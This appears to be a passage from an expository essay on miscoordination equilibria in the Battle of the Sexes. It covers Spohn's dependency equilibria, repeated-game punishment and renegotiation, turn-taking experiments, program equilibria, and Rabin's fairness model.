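Each player insists two-thirds of the time in every row, so someone who watched only Ann could not tell which row she was in. The rows differ in how far the two choices go together. Let ρ be the correlation between Ann's insisting and Bob's, which is 1 if they always do the same and 0 if their choices are independent. Then each player expects

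2/3 × (1 − ρ).

At x = 2/9 the correlation is zero, and this is the mixed Nash equilibrium from earlier. At x = 1/3 the correlation is −1/2. Bob is certain to insist if Ann concedes, and he concedes half the time if she insists, so either action is worth 1 to her. This is still a bad equilibrium, because meeting at Bach would give Ann 2 and still give Bob 1.

### When they never meet

At x = 0, Bob insists whenever Ann insists and concedes whenever she concedes, so he goes to Stravinsky when she goes to Bach and to Bach when she goes to Stravinsky. Each of her actions meets the worst reply and gives her a payoff of 0, so she has no reason to prefer either. Bob is in the same position. This is the worst of what Spohn calls the game's "very bad" equilibria.

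Here Ann expects to miss Bob, and she does, whereas in the clash of reasonable guesses she insisted because she expected him to concede. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove that if rational players have the same beliefs about how their choices go together, and know this about each other, those beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. By "rational" they mean that each player picks an action with the highest payoff, conditional on picking it. So at x = 0, Ann and Bob could know each other's expectations completely and still spend every evening apart.

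A mediator could not get them to behave like this. If the mediator tells Ann to insist, she can infer that Bob has the same instruction, so she would get 0 by obeying and 1 by conceding. If the mediator tells her to concede, she would get 2 by insisting. So x = 0 is not a correlated equilibrium. By the conditions in the section on randomising, only the members of the family with x of at least 2/9 are correlated equilibria.

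Without a mediator, a player who reasoned this way at x = 0 would keep wavering. When Ann was about to insist, she would take this as a sign that Bob was insisting and want to concede, but once she was about to concede, she would want to insist again. In a dependency equilibrium she doesn't waver, because she evaluates each action using only what she would infer about Bob from that same action.

This can happen even when the players agree about the concerts. In the variant where both prefer Bach, Spohn and colleagues also find equilibria in which the players never meet. They call this an "unhappy dependence".

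### Insisting every time

At x = 0 the players still concede together on one evening in three. Spohn's list of equilibria for this game doesn't include the case where both insist every time, but a short calculation shows that that case meets his definition.

For each whole number r from 4 upwards, let

- both insist with probability 1 − 1/r − 2/r²;
- both concede with probability 1/r;
- both be at Bach with probability 1/r², and both be at Stravinsky with probability 1/r².

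All four probabilities are positive, and the first approaches 1 as r grows. Ann expects 2/(r² − r − 1) given that she insists and 1/(r + 1) given that she concedes. Bob's figures are the same.

| r | Chance that both insist | Payoff from insisting | Payoff from conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 0.022 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 98.98% | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 0.000002 | 0.000999 |

Both payoffs approach 0, so insisting is as good as conceding in the limit, and it is a dependency equilibrium for both players to insist with certainty. If Ann conceded, Bob would almost certainly have conceded too.

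At every step of this sequence, conceding is slightly better than insisting, and the two are equal only in the limit. Spohn and colleagues wonder whether the definition should rule out equilibria of this kind. Doing so would not remove this one, because their version of the definition requires each action, but not each combination of actions, to have a positive probability. The probability that both players insist can then be 1 − 1/r and the probability that both concede 1/r, so each action has a payoff of exactly 0 at every step.

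The same is true when both players concede for certain, and for any mixture of the two, because the equations above hold for any I and C when B and S are zero.

Mathematicians have since studied these equilibria geometrically. Each set of four probabilities is a point in a tetrahedron, with one certain outcome at each corner. The equations that make each player's actions equally good define a curve. For most games with two players and two actions each, it is an *elliptic curve*, a type of smooth curve, but in the Battle of the Sexes it breaks into simpler pieces. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry*, find that these pieces meet the tetrahedron in two separate points and two line segments.

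The points are the two outcomes in which Ann and Bob are certain to meet. One segment is the x family. The other is the edge between both insisting and both conceding, where they never meet, and the x family touches it at x = 0. Together with the algebra above, this shows that the game has no other dependency equilibria.

Portakal and Windisch had to choose their definition carefully to get this result. They first required all of a player's actions to be worth the same in the limit, even those the player never takes. Under that definition, the two meetings were not equilibria, because Ann gets 2 at Bach and can never expect as much from Stravinsky. Both insisting for certain was an equilibrium, because every action was worth 0. They then allowed the approximating numbers to be something other than real probabilities, which makes the meetings equilibria too. All four certain outcomes are now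 equilibria in any two-by-two game, such as the Battle of the Sexes, where each player's payoff changes whenever exactly one player switches.

### How one choice can be evidence of another

The obvious objection is that Ann's choice can't affect Bob's, because they choose separately. If each choice depended on the other, there would be a causal loop. Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them for this reason.

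Spohn changed his mind because of a principle he takes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things are correlated, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The common cause is the food in the case of the dinner guests, and for the players Spohn points to the beliefs and desires each acts on. These take time to form and can influence each other as they do, even if the final choices cannot.

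Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals whom the police question in separate cells. If the two have worked together for years, they have had many chances to form linked expectations, and they need not give these up when they are separated. Ann and Bob may likewise have spent years learning from each other when to stand firm.

A defender of standard game theory might reply that a choice is an outside intervention with no causes in the model, so it can be evidence only of its own effects. Spohn and colleagues answer that decision theory itself explains a choice by the chooser's beliefs and desires. A choice therefore has causes, and someone else's choice may share them.

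That is a good answer to the charge of magical thinking. Ann can take her choice as a sign of Bob's without believing that she controls him. Philosophers have long disputed whether she should act on such a sign. *Evidential* decision theory rates an action by what one could expect given that one took it, while *causal* decision theory rates it by what it would bring about. Spohn and colleagues expect dependency equilibria to appeal to evidential decision theorists, though they don't think the concept depends on that theory.

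The two theories give Ann very different figures at x = 0. Bob is at Bach on one evening in three. If she treats that as fixed, Bach is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 to her, and Stravinsky is worth the same, 1 × 2/3. Yet she gets 0 every time, so the evidential figure is the better forecast of her evening. But she can't use it to work out what would happen if she acted against her inclination, which she needs to know if she wants to escape.

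Spohn discusses escape in an imaginary dialogue with a critic about the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He wants to show that cooperation can be rational even if they play only once. The critic objects that a player linked to the other is free to break the link and would gain by doing so. Spohn's side calls this "the hardest question of all". His tentative answer is that the players may be jointly committed to cooperating, so that it would be irrational for either to break away.

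Even if that answer is right, it doesn't explain why Ann and Bob would stay apart. Breaking the link harms the other player in the prisoner's dilemma, but at x = 0 it would help both players, so neither has any reason to be committed to the link.

### Breaking the link with a die

Ann can guarantee herself an average payoff of 2/3 by rolling a die to choose her concert with the right odds. How, then, can she get less than that in equilibrium?

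The definition compares only the actions in the payoff table, which don't include rolling a die. Spohn treats mixed strategies only as a description of what others believe about a player, not as something the player does. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove that nobody's payoff in a dependency equilibrium can be below what they could guarantee with a single action, which is 0 for Ann and Bob.

Now suppose we add the die to Ann's actions. Rolling it is worth 2/3 to her wherever Bob is, whatever she can infer about him from her decision to roll, as long as she can infer nothing more from the number that comes up. No equilibrium can now give her less than 2/3. This removes every member of the x family below 2/9, as well as both insisting and both conceding for certain. The members from 2/9 upwards remain.

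Ann would stay trapped only if she believed that Bob will match the die as well, insisting when the roll has her insist and conceding when it has her concede. Spohn's common causes give her no reason to believe this, because a shared past may have shaped how she and Bob think but doesn't affect how a die lands.

The very bad equilibria therefore apply only to players who never think of randomising or who don't trust themselves to follow the result. That may well describe many couples, but it is narrower than the claim that two rational people can be trapped this way.

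### Better outcomes that also qualify

Spohn developed the concept to explain cooperation, and one of his results shows how it does so. An outcome that occurs with certainty is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. In Spohn's proof, the players almost always produce that outcome but occasionally play the Nash equilibrium instead. A player who does their part in the outcome can be almost certain that the other is doing the same. A player who does anything else has evidence that this is one of the rare occasions when they are playing the Nash equilibrium, and then no action gives that player a higher payoff than the equilibrium does.

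In Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, though both would do better if they both cooperated. But if defecting is a sign that the other player is defecting too, a player no longer expects to get 3 from it. Kidambi and colleagues prove that every game of this type, where another outcome is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium, has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are also better for both.

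This result adds nothing for Ann and Bob, because it covers only the two meetings, which are already Nash equilibria. But Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove a stronger version, in which an outcome qualifies if it is at least as good for everyone as some *dependency* equilibrium. The dependency equilibrium at x = 0 gives both players a payoff of zero, and no outcome in the table gives either player less, so all four cells qualify. This agrees with the calculation for both insisting.

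A very bad equilibrium makes it easier for other outcomes to be equilibria, because players expect it to follow if they deviate. The expectation that any deviation will meet the worst reply supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same kind of expectation can keep the players apart in the Battle of the Sexes.

*Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Johannes Treutlein, 2023) generalises Spohn's result to players who may be unsure what kind of agent they are dealing with. The paper is about agents who can't communicate but take their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. The generalised result supports compromises such as Nash's bargaining solution, the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains.

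For Ann and Bob, the compromise with the largest product is the shared coin, which gives each of them 1.5 on average. But the coin is not a dependency equilibrium, because Ann expects 2 given that she goes to Bach and only 1 given that she goes to Stravinsky, so she would sometimes be taking the worse action. This counts against the concept as a guide to what sensible people would do, because it excludes a plan that both players would happily follow and includes one under which they never meet.

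One response is to keep the definition but expect rational players to end up only in the best equilibria it allows. Spohn argues for this in the prisoner's dilemma. He holds that rationality requires the players to be linked in the way that is best for both, because only then can each expect the highest possible payoff. The critic in the dialogue objects that this sounds as if the players should choose their beliefs to suit themselves. Spohn's side denies this, replying that the players believe they are both rational and that their other expectations follow from that belief.

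If this argument works, it also rules out x = 0 and the rest of the x family. It still leaves both meetings, which Ann and Bob rank differently. Spohn admits that linked beliefs help little when there are several best equilibria, and refers the problem to bargaining theory. In the later manuscript, Spohn and colleagues leave the choice among equilibria open.

I doubt the argument works when the link comes from a shared past. If Ann has learned from years of experience that Bob is stubborn exactly when she is, that is a fact about them, and it remains true even if a different pattern would suit them better.

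### Who could expect the worst from every choice?

Ann could arrive at her expectations at x = 0 by thinking that Bob is like her, even though they make it sound as if he were trying to avoid her. Some philosophers have defended cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with what Spohn calls the mirror principle, which holds that two people in the same decision situation will act in the same way. If both players believe this, they expect either to cooperate together or to defect together, and cooperating together is better.

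Ann and Bob are also in the same situation if we describe their actions as insisting and conceding. The mirror principle, which makes cooperation look sensible in the other game, then implies that they will either both insist or both concede, so they will never meet.

The principle gives the opposite answer if we describe the actions by the names of the concerts, because people who act alike then go to the same place and always meet. So Ann must think specifically that she and Bob are alike in how stubborn they are, and not in which concert they choose. Spohn finds the mirror principle too hasty in any case, because it leaves out causes and is hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

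Ann must also be completely sure that Bob will match her choice. Suppose she thinks there is a probability k that he will match her, whether she insists or concedes. Insisting is then worth 2(1 − k) to her and conceding is worth 1 − k. If k is 99%, these are 0.02 and 0.01. Insisting is still twice as good, so she always insists, and so does Bob if he thinks the same way. She will soon learn from experience that insisting gets her nothing. If she still thinks that conceding has a 1% chance of success, she will then prefer to concede.

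The members of the family just above x = 0 require a precise balance rather than certainty. Ann must think she is exactly twice as likely to meet Bob if she concedes as if she insists. At x = 0.02, for example, the chances are 6% and 3%. If she thinks they are 5% and 3%, she will always insist.

Spohn and colleagues suggest a simple way people could come to have linked beliefs. In a standard model of learning, each player counts how often the other has taken each action. Each player could instead record what they both did, and use that record to work out what to expect from the other given each of their own actions.

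In the earlier example, the couple both insist on Monday, both concede on Tuesday, and keep alternating. After ten evenings, Ann's record shows that whenever she went to one concert, Bob was at the other, and Bob's record shows the same pattern. If they go by these records, each expects 0 from both Bach and Stravinsky, and their beliefs form a dependency equilibrium without either having to start with a strange theory about the other.

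But one chance meeting is enough to end it. Suppose they both go to Bach on the eleventh evening. Ann has now been to Bach six times and met Bob once, so she values it at 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, while Stravinsky is still worth 0 to her. Bob has also been to Bach six times and met Ann once, so he values it at 1/6 and Stravinsky at 0. Both go to Bach on the twelfth evening, meet again, and have even more reason to go there on the thirteenth. Such a meeting would probably come soon, because until then both concerts were worth 0 to each of them and neither had a reason to prefer one. If each had tossed a coin to choose, they would have had an even chance of meeting on any given evening.

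Spohn notes that his proposal resembles *conjectural variations*, an old theory of markets with two sellers in which each expects the other to react to its decision, even though both decide at the same time. The economist James Friedman concluded in 1983 that the idea makes no sense for a single simultaneous decision, and he read the models as implicitly describing a process over time. Spohn is unsure whether his account can rescue the theory. Friedman's reading also suits Ann and Bob, because if they play again next week, Bob can see where Ann went tonight and choose his reply.

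## Punishment in repeated play

If Ann and Bob play every week, each can punish the other's choice in later weeks. The threat of punishment can keep them in a pattern that includes evenings apart, even though each knows where the other will be and either could switch to join the other.

For this, Ann only needs to believe that Bob will remember her choice next week, not that his choice tonight will somehow match hers. The same is true for Bob.

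### How harsh a punishment can be

A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest expected payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. Suppose Bob wants to hurt Ann. She will choose whichever concert gives her the higher expected payoff, given Bob's probability of attending each, so he hurts her most by making the two equally good for her. His probabilities in the mixed equilibrium do this and leave her with 2/3. Ann can likewise hold Bob to 2/3 and no lower.

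Bob can punish Ann more harshly by randomising. If he had to pick one concert, his harshest punishment would be to go to Stravinsky every time, and Ann would still get a payoff of 1 by joining him.

Two players who punish each other in this way are playing the mixed equilibrium, and each gets their security level. Ueda and Fujita (2025), in *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, use the same payoff table and look for strategies that fix the other player's long-run average payoff whatever the other does. The only average these strategies can enforce is 2/3, and a player enforces it by insisting two-thirds of the time. If Bob does this, Ann can neither raise nor lower her average payoff.

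### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem* got its name because game theorists knew for years before anyone published a proof that repetition allows a huge range of outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it roughly as follows. Players can get various pairs of average payoffs by moving among the cells of the table over time. If any such pair gives each player more than their minmax payoff, and both care enough about the future, then some Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game has those averages.

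In the proof, the players follow whatever pattern of play produces the average payoffs. If one player deviates, the other holds that player to the minmax payoff forever. Deviating may raise a player's payoff for one evening, but a patient player loses more later.

For Ann and Bob, the theorem covers payoffs of 1.5 each, which they get by always meeting and taking turns. It also covers payoffs of 0.7 each, which is less than either would get by giving way every week.

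Permanent miscoordination is not a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because Ann can roll her die every evening and average 2/3 however Bob reacts. The dependency equilibrium in which the players never meet therefore has no counterpart in repeated play.

The couple can miss each other on at most 5/9 of evenings. Each must average at least 2/3, or 4/3 between them, and every meeting gives them a combined payoff of 3, so they must meet on at least 4/9 of evenings. If they are apart for a share f of evenings and take turns choosing the event on the rest, each averages 1.5(1 − f), which is at least 2/3 as long as f is no more than 5/9. The folk theorem covers every share below 5/9, and playing the mixed equilibrium every evening gives a share of 5/9.

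### A cycle with one bad evening in three

Suppose Ann and Bob repeat a three-evening cycle. On the first evening both go to Bach, on the second both go to Stravinsky, and on the third each goes to their own preferred concert, so they miss each other. If either departs from the cycle, both play the mixed equilibrium on every later evening.

Let δ be the weight a player puts on next week's payoff compared with tonight's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next week counts 90% as much as the same payoff tonight, either because the player is impatient or because there is a 10% chance that tonight is the last time they play.

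On the first two evenings nobody is tempted, because a player who departed would lose tonight's meeting as well as the later ones. On the third evening, a player who concedes gets 1 tonight and 2/3 on every evening after that, which is worth

1 + (2/3) × δ/(1 − δ).

A player who sticks to the cycle gets 0 tonight and then starts it again from Bach. Bob gets 1 there and has to wait another week for his 2, so for him this is worth

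δ(1 + 2δ)/(1 − δ³).

Ann gets her 2 first, so her bracket is 2 + δ. She always has more to lose than Bob, so whether the cycle holds depends on his temptation to deviate.

| Weight on the next evening (δ) | Conceding on the third evening | Bob's value of carrying on | Ann's value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| 0.7 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 3.67 | 4.26 | 4.59 |
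| 0.9 | 7.00 | 9.30 | 9.63 |

Bob carries on if δ³ + 4δ² + δ ≥ 3, which holds when δ is at least about 0.70. Ann carries on if δ³ + δ² + 4δ ≥ 3, which holds when δ is at least about 0.60. If the cycle began with Stravinsky, Bob and Ann would swap conditions.

When the discount factor is above 0.70, two people can therefore keep spending every third evening apart, even though each knows exactly what the other will do. Each averages about 1 per evening, although they could average 1.5 by leaving out the third evening. The cycle is a bad equilibrium of the repeated game because it is stable but Pareto-inferior.

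The punishment can be temporary. When δ is 0.9, playing the mixed equilibrium for four evenings and then returning to the cycle is enough to deter Bob from deviating, but three evenings are too few.

Patient players can also sustain much longer runs of miscoordination. Suppose they plan to both insist for some number of evenings and then take turns forever, starting with Bach, with the same threat against anyone who gives way early. At a weight of 0.9, they can miss each other up to seven times in a row. At 0.99, the limit is eighty, or about a year and a half of weekly evenings. Either player could have got 1 on any of those evenings by conceding.

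Punishment can sustain miscoordination even when the players know which evening is the last, because the Battle of the Sexes still has good and bad equilibria to choose between at the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the only equilibrium of the last round, so nobody can reward or punish anyone there, and the same then applies to the round before. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, describes how Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna used this choice of equilibria in 1985 to show that a game with several equilibria can have a wide range of outcomes when players repeat it often enough, including rounds in which they fail to coordinate. Ann and Bob need only three evenings for this. They both insist on their own preference on the first, meet at Bach on the second and meet at Stravinsky on the third. If either departs from this plan, they play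 the mixed equilibrium on the remaining evenings. Without discounting, Bob gets 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 by going along and 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 7/3 by conceding on the first evening.

### Would they carry out the punishment?

A threat works only if the other player believes it. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium requires the strategies to be in equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. The strategies in the simple proof of the folk theorem fail this test in some games, because holding someone to their minmax payoff can hurt the punisher more than the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem for two players by making the punishment temporary. Both players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original pattern. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

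Ann and Bob don't need the repair because their punishment is itself an equilibrium of the one-evening game, so neither can gain by abandoning it alone. *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Manea, 2016), gives the general rule. If some one-shot equilibrium gives all players exactly their minmax payoffs, then patient enough players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs above that level in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Ann is also indifferent between the concerts, so she gains nothing by changing the odds with which she randomises. Bob therefore doesn't have to check those odds, which would be hard to do by watching where she goes.

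There is less reason to think people would use this threat. In *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, Romero and Zhang (2018) had pairs of students play versions of the Battle of the Sexes for about a hundred rounds at a time and found no evidence that anyone played the mixed equilibrium.

### Would they agree to forget it?

Subgame perfection requires only that neither player gain by deviating alone. But the punishment gives each player 2/3 an evening, while the cycle would give each about 1, so after Bob has conceded once, both would do better if they agreed to overlook it. If Bob expects that, he can concede on the third evening without being punished later, and the cycle breaks down.

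Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, were sceptical of such threats for this reason. They call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of the continuations of play it prescribes is strictly worse for both players than another it prescribes after a different history.

The cycle fails this test even if nobody ever departs from it. When δ is 0.9, Bob expects an average payoff of 0.93 just before the third evening, and Ann expects 0.96. If they skipped ahead to Bach, the averages would rise to 1.03 and 1.07. Both would agree to skip the third evening, and if they did so every time, they would be taking turns.

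A milder threat can't sustain the cycle. Suppose that if Bob concedes, the couple will meet at Bach every evening from then on. This punishes Bob without hurting Ann, so she wouldn't want to renegotiate. But Bob then gets 1 an evening, starting tonight, and from the third evening onwards the cycle is worth less than that to him at any δ below 1.

Weak renegotiation-proofness still allows some waste. Playing the mixed equilibrium every evening satisfies it, because the plan contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's general condition requires, for each player, a punishment that holds the offender below their payoff under the plan and gives the other player at least as much as the plan does. If Bob is the offender, he can go to Bach every evening while Ann goes there slightly more than two-thirds of the time. He then gets just over 2/3 and she gets about 4/3. With punishments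 like this, nearly every pair of averages above 2/3 satisfies the condition when the players are patient enough. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a false step in their proof, but the condition still holds. A weakly renegotiation-proof plan can therefore give Ann and Bob an average of 1 each, as long as it doesn't schedule evenings that both would like to skip.

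Farrell and Maskin's stronger test also rejects an equilibrium if, at any point, both players would do better under another weakly renegotiation-proof one. Schedules under which Ann and Bob always meet are all weakly renegotiation-proof, since changing the order of the concerts can't make both better off. If δ is at least 1/2, they can divide the gains in any proportion between 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 by choosing the order. Any plan that sometimes leaves them apart is then worse for both than some schedule of meetings, so only plans without miscoordination pass the test.

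This assumes that the players can talk between rounds and are good at reaching agreement. Players like that would be unlikely to have fallen into the cycle in the first place. The folk theorem shows that the cycle could last, but it gives no reason to expect that it will.

### Taking turns

Going to Bach one week and Stravinsky the next gives each player an average payoff of 1.5. This needs no threats and works however patient the players are, because each week's choices are an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The players only have to agree on whose preferred concert comes first.

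If the couple will alternate, it matters little whose favourite comes first. Suppose Ann and Bob can't talk and each randomises until they happen to meet, after which they alternate. When δ is 0.9, meeting first at one's own favourite is worth 15.3 in total and meeting first at the other's is worth 14.7. Because the difference is so small, each insists on their own favourite about 55% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 67% in the one-shot game. They then have nearly an even chance of meeting each evening, and take about two evenings on average to meet.

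People often take turns in laboratory versions of the repeated game. Romero and Zhang report that up to 60% of pairs failed to coordinate in earlier one-shot experiments, while Kuzmics and colleagues, in 2014, found turn-taking in more than 80% of their repeated games. In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision*, where players could see each other's moves, 10 of 19 human pairs took turns, switching either every round or in blocks. Another five pairs settled on one player's preferred option.

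Turn-taking requires both players to switch actions at the same moment. Zhao (2021) found that when play was divided into rounds, players often alternated each round. Players who could move at any time had no natural moment to switch, and a signal with no effect on the payoffs helped them greatly. *Compromise or Alternation?*, a 2026 experiment, also gave players a compromise option. It treats alternation as harder to coordinate on than compromise, since a pair can keep to a compromise by doing the same thing every round.

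The high success rates also depend on equal stakes. In Romero and Zhang's experiment with 144 students, players earned nothing for meeting at the other player's favourite and lost 1 for missing each other. Meeting at one's own favourite paid one player 10 and the other between 10 and 50, depending on the game. If the prizes are 20 and 10, the pair earns the most in total by always meeting where the prize is 20. Taking equal turns gives both players the same opportunities, but to earn the same amount they have to meet at the 10 twice for every time they meet at the 20. When the prizes were unequal, fewer than half of the pairs coordinated successfully. Most of those that did either equalised their earnings or compromised between equality and the highest total, and very few pursued only the highest total.

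The students' earlier experience affected how they played. Half of the groups started with equal prizes and moved towards unequal ones, while the other half did the reverse. Groups that started with the most unequal prizes were more likely to equalise earnings and less likely to take equal turns. In the groups that started with equal prizes, alternating had satisfied every idea of fairness at once, and some of them seem to have kept alternating out of habit.

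Conventions can also break down when players doubt each other's character. Rasmusen adds a small chance that each player can only insist on their preferred concert. If the couple always meet at Stravinsky, Ann can now pretend to be such a player by going to Bach. Bob concludes that she will never yield and joins her, so the convention breaks down. A convention of always meeting at Bach breaks down in the same way. According to Rasmusen, of the three equilibria that repeat a one-shot equilibrium every evening, only the mixed one survives, and it leaves both players worse off than either convention would.

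The last step is doubtful in a long relationship. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that Ann can only insist, and then sees her insist ten times in a row. He should raise that estimate to about 37%, because a player using the equilibrium odds would insist that many times in a row less than 2% of the time. He would then no longer be indifferent and would start conceding. Pretending to be stubborn can therefore benefit Ann against the mixed equilibrium too, though more slowly.

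### Programs that read each other

Bob can normally punish Ann only on a second evening, because he has to see what she did before he can react. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how two players can threaten each other in a game they play only once. Each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them, and each program can read the other's text before it decides.

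Tennenholtz had software agents on the internet in mind, which act for their users in auctions, for example. For Ann and Bob, a program could work like this:

1. Compare the other player's program with this one, character by character.
2. If the two are identical, play the part this program assigns to its owner.
3. If they differ, go to the owner's favourite with probability 2/3.

Both players can submit the same program text even if their roles differ, because the program can check which player submitted it. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. If Ann changes hers, Bob's program detects the change and limits her payoff to 2/3, so she has no reason to change it as long as the original plan gives her at least that much.

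Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any combination of mixed strategies that gives each player at least their minmax payoff. For example, both players can toss fair coins, which pays each 3/4, because Bob's program would punish Ann for insisting instead. The programs can also sustain worse plans, such as both playing safe by insisting only one-third of the time, which pays each 2/3.

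A player's expected payoff in equilibrium can't fall below 2/3, because the player can always submit a program that ignores the other's text and chooses between the concerts with the die's odds. The other program can read those odds but not the outcome of the roll, so the player expects 2/3 whatever the other program does. Two programs that make both players always insist on their preferred concerts are therefore not an equilibrium.

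Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately. They can always both choose Bach, or always both choose Stravinsky, but without a shared coin the most they can give the players equally is 3/4 each, by both flipping fair coins. Fortnow (2008) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Kalai and colleagues extended Tennenholtz's result to correlated play in a more general model of commitment, which makes 1.5 each possible.

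Comparing texts is a crude way for a program to recognise a partner. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that two programs with the same purpose will punish each other if their code differs slightly. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. This resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated play that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Oesterheld generalises the method to turn strategies for other repeated games into programs for a single round.

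Even when programs tolerate differences in wording, the players still have to write the same plan into them. If Ann's program sends both players to Bach and Bob's sends both to Stravinsky, each program detects the difference and starts punishing. The players then miss each other five times in nine, as in the mixed equilibrium, although either plan would have given both of them a payoff of at least 1.

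## Hostility that makes staying apart worthwhile

When Bob punishes Ann in a repeated game, he is protecting his later payoffs. But people sometimes hurt those who have hurt them even when doing so leaves them worse off overall. If Ann and Bob feel this way, each may prefer an evening alone to joining the other, even if they will never play again.

Rabin (1993) used this game in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* to introduce a model of such feelings. Suppose Ann believes that Bob will go to Stravinsky and that he expects her to go to Bach. He could join her at Bach, so she concludes that he is giving up his own payoff to hurt her. She may then want to hurt him back by going to Bach, although she would get more by joining him. If Bob thinks the same about her, both insist and neither wants to change. Unlike the couple who clashed through reasonable guesses, Ann and Bob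 each know that the other will insist.

### Measuring kindness

Rabin built on the "psychological games" of John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, in which a player's satisfaction can depend on beliefs as well as actions. Ann's satisfaction depends on what she does, where she believes Bob will be, and where she believes he expects her to be.

To judge how kind Bob is to her, Ann considers the payoffs he could give her if she went where he expects. His kindness is

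f_B = (π − π_e) / (π_h − π_min)

- π is the payoff that his action gives her.
- π_h and π_min are the highest and lowest payoffs he could give her.
- π_e is the *equitable payoff*, halfway between π_h and the lowest payoff he could give her without waste. An option is wasteful if it is Pareto-inferior to another of his options.

Kindness ranges from −1 to ½, and it is 0 if Bob's choice makes no difference to Ann. Her kindness to him, f_A, follows the same formula, based on where she believes he will be. Her overall utility is

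U = u + f_B × (1 + f_A)

where u is her ordinary payoff. If she thinks Bob is being unkind, f_B is negative and she gains by being unkind in return. The 1 doesn't affect her choice, because she takes f_B as given, but it allows bad treatment to lower her utility.

In a *fairness equilibrium*, each player's action gives them the highest utility available, and all their beliefs about each other's actions and expectations are correct.

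### When both insist

When the players meet, the one at their favourite event gets 2X and the other gets X, so a larger X means higher stakes. The usual table has X = 1. Suppose both players insist on their favourites, and both know this.

Bob expects Ann at Bach, so he could give her 2X by joining her or 0 by staying away. Joining her would also be better for him, which makes staying away wasteful. The equitable payoff is therefore 2X, and his kindness is

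f_B = (0 − 2X) / (2X − 0) = −1.

By the same reasoning, Ann's kindness to him is −1 if she insists and 0 if she concedes. Her utility is

- 0 + (−1) × (1 − 1) = 0 if she insists;
- X + (−1) × (1 + 0) = X − 1 if she concedes.

She is willing to insist if X is at most 1, and so is Bob, so both insisting is then a fairness equilibrium.

If both concede, either could get 2X by switching alone. Bob's kindness is again −1, since he could have given Ann X but gives her 0. Conceding is worth 0 to her and insisting is worth 2X − 1, so both conceding is an equilibrium only if X is at most ½.

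Rabin states the condition for both players insisting as X < 1. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, wrote a computer program to find fairness equilibria and obtained the limits 1 and ½. They include the end points, where the players are indifferent. Rabin suggests that both insisting may be more likely than both conceding, because it remains an equilibrium at stakes where both conceding is not.

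Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium whatever the stakes. When both players are at Bach, neither could raise the other's payoff by going elsewhere, so neither has any unkindness to repay.

Both insisting is a bad equilibrium even if we count the satisfaction of revenge, since each player's utility is 0 and either meeting would give them X or 2X. Rabin writes that revenge only partly makes up for being treated badly. Here it makes up for the bad treatment completely, because 1 + f_A is zero, but the players still lose their evening together.

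### Randomising with a grudge

Rabin concentrates on players who don't randomise, but his formulas also apply to the mixed equilibrium. When Bob insists two-thirds of the time, Ann expects the same payoff from either concert. But he could have raised her payoff by always conceding, without lowering his own, so she resents him. Insisting lowers his payoff without lowering hers, so she would always insist. The mixed equilibrium is therefore not a fairness equilibrium, however large or small the payoffs are.

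If X is above 1, there is another equilibrium in which both randomise. When Bob insists with a probability s above 2/3, his kindness is −s. Insisting is then worth 2X(1 − s) to Ann and conceding is worth sX − s. The two are equal when

s = 2X / (3X − 1).

| Stakes (X) | Chance that each insists | Chance of being apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | 71% | 59% |
| 10 | 69% | 57% |
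| Very large | 67% | 56% |

Resentment makes both players more stubborn than in the ordinary mixed equilibrium, but the difference disappears as the stakes grow.

### Why changing the payoffs is not enough

It might seem simpler to add Ann's feelings to the payoff table and look for ordinary Nash equilibria. Rabin shows that this can't work. Suppose X = ½ and Ann is certain that Bob will be at Stravinsky. Her utility depends on what she thinks he expects of her:

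| Where Ann thinks Bob expects her | Her utility at Bach | Her utility at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| At Stravinsky | 0 | ½ |
| At Bach | 0 | −½ |

She strictly prefers Stravinsky in the first case and Bach in the second, although Bob does the same thing in both. An ordinary table has only one payoff for each combination of actions, so it can't represent both preferences.
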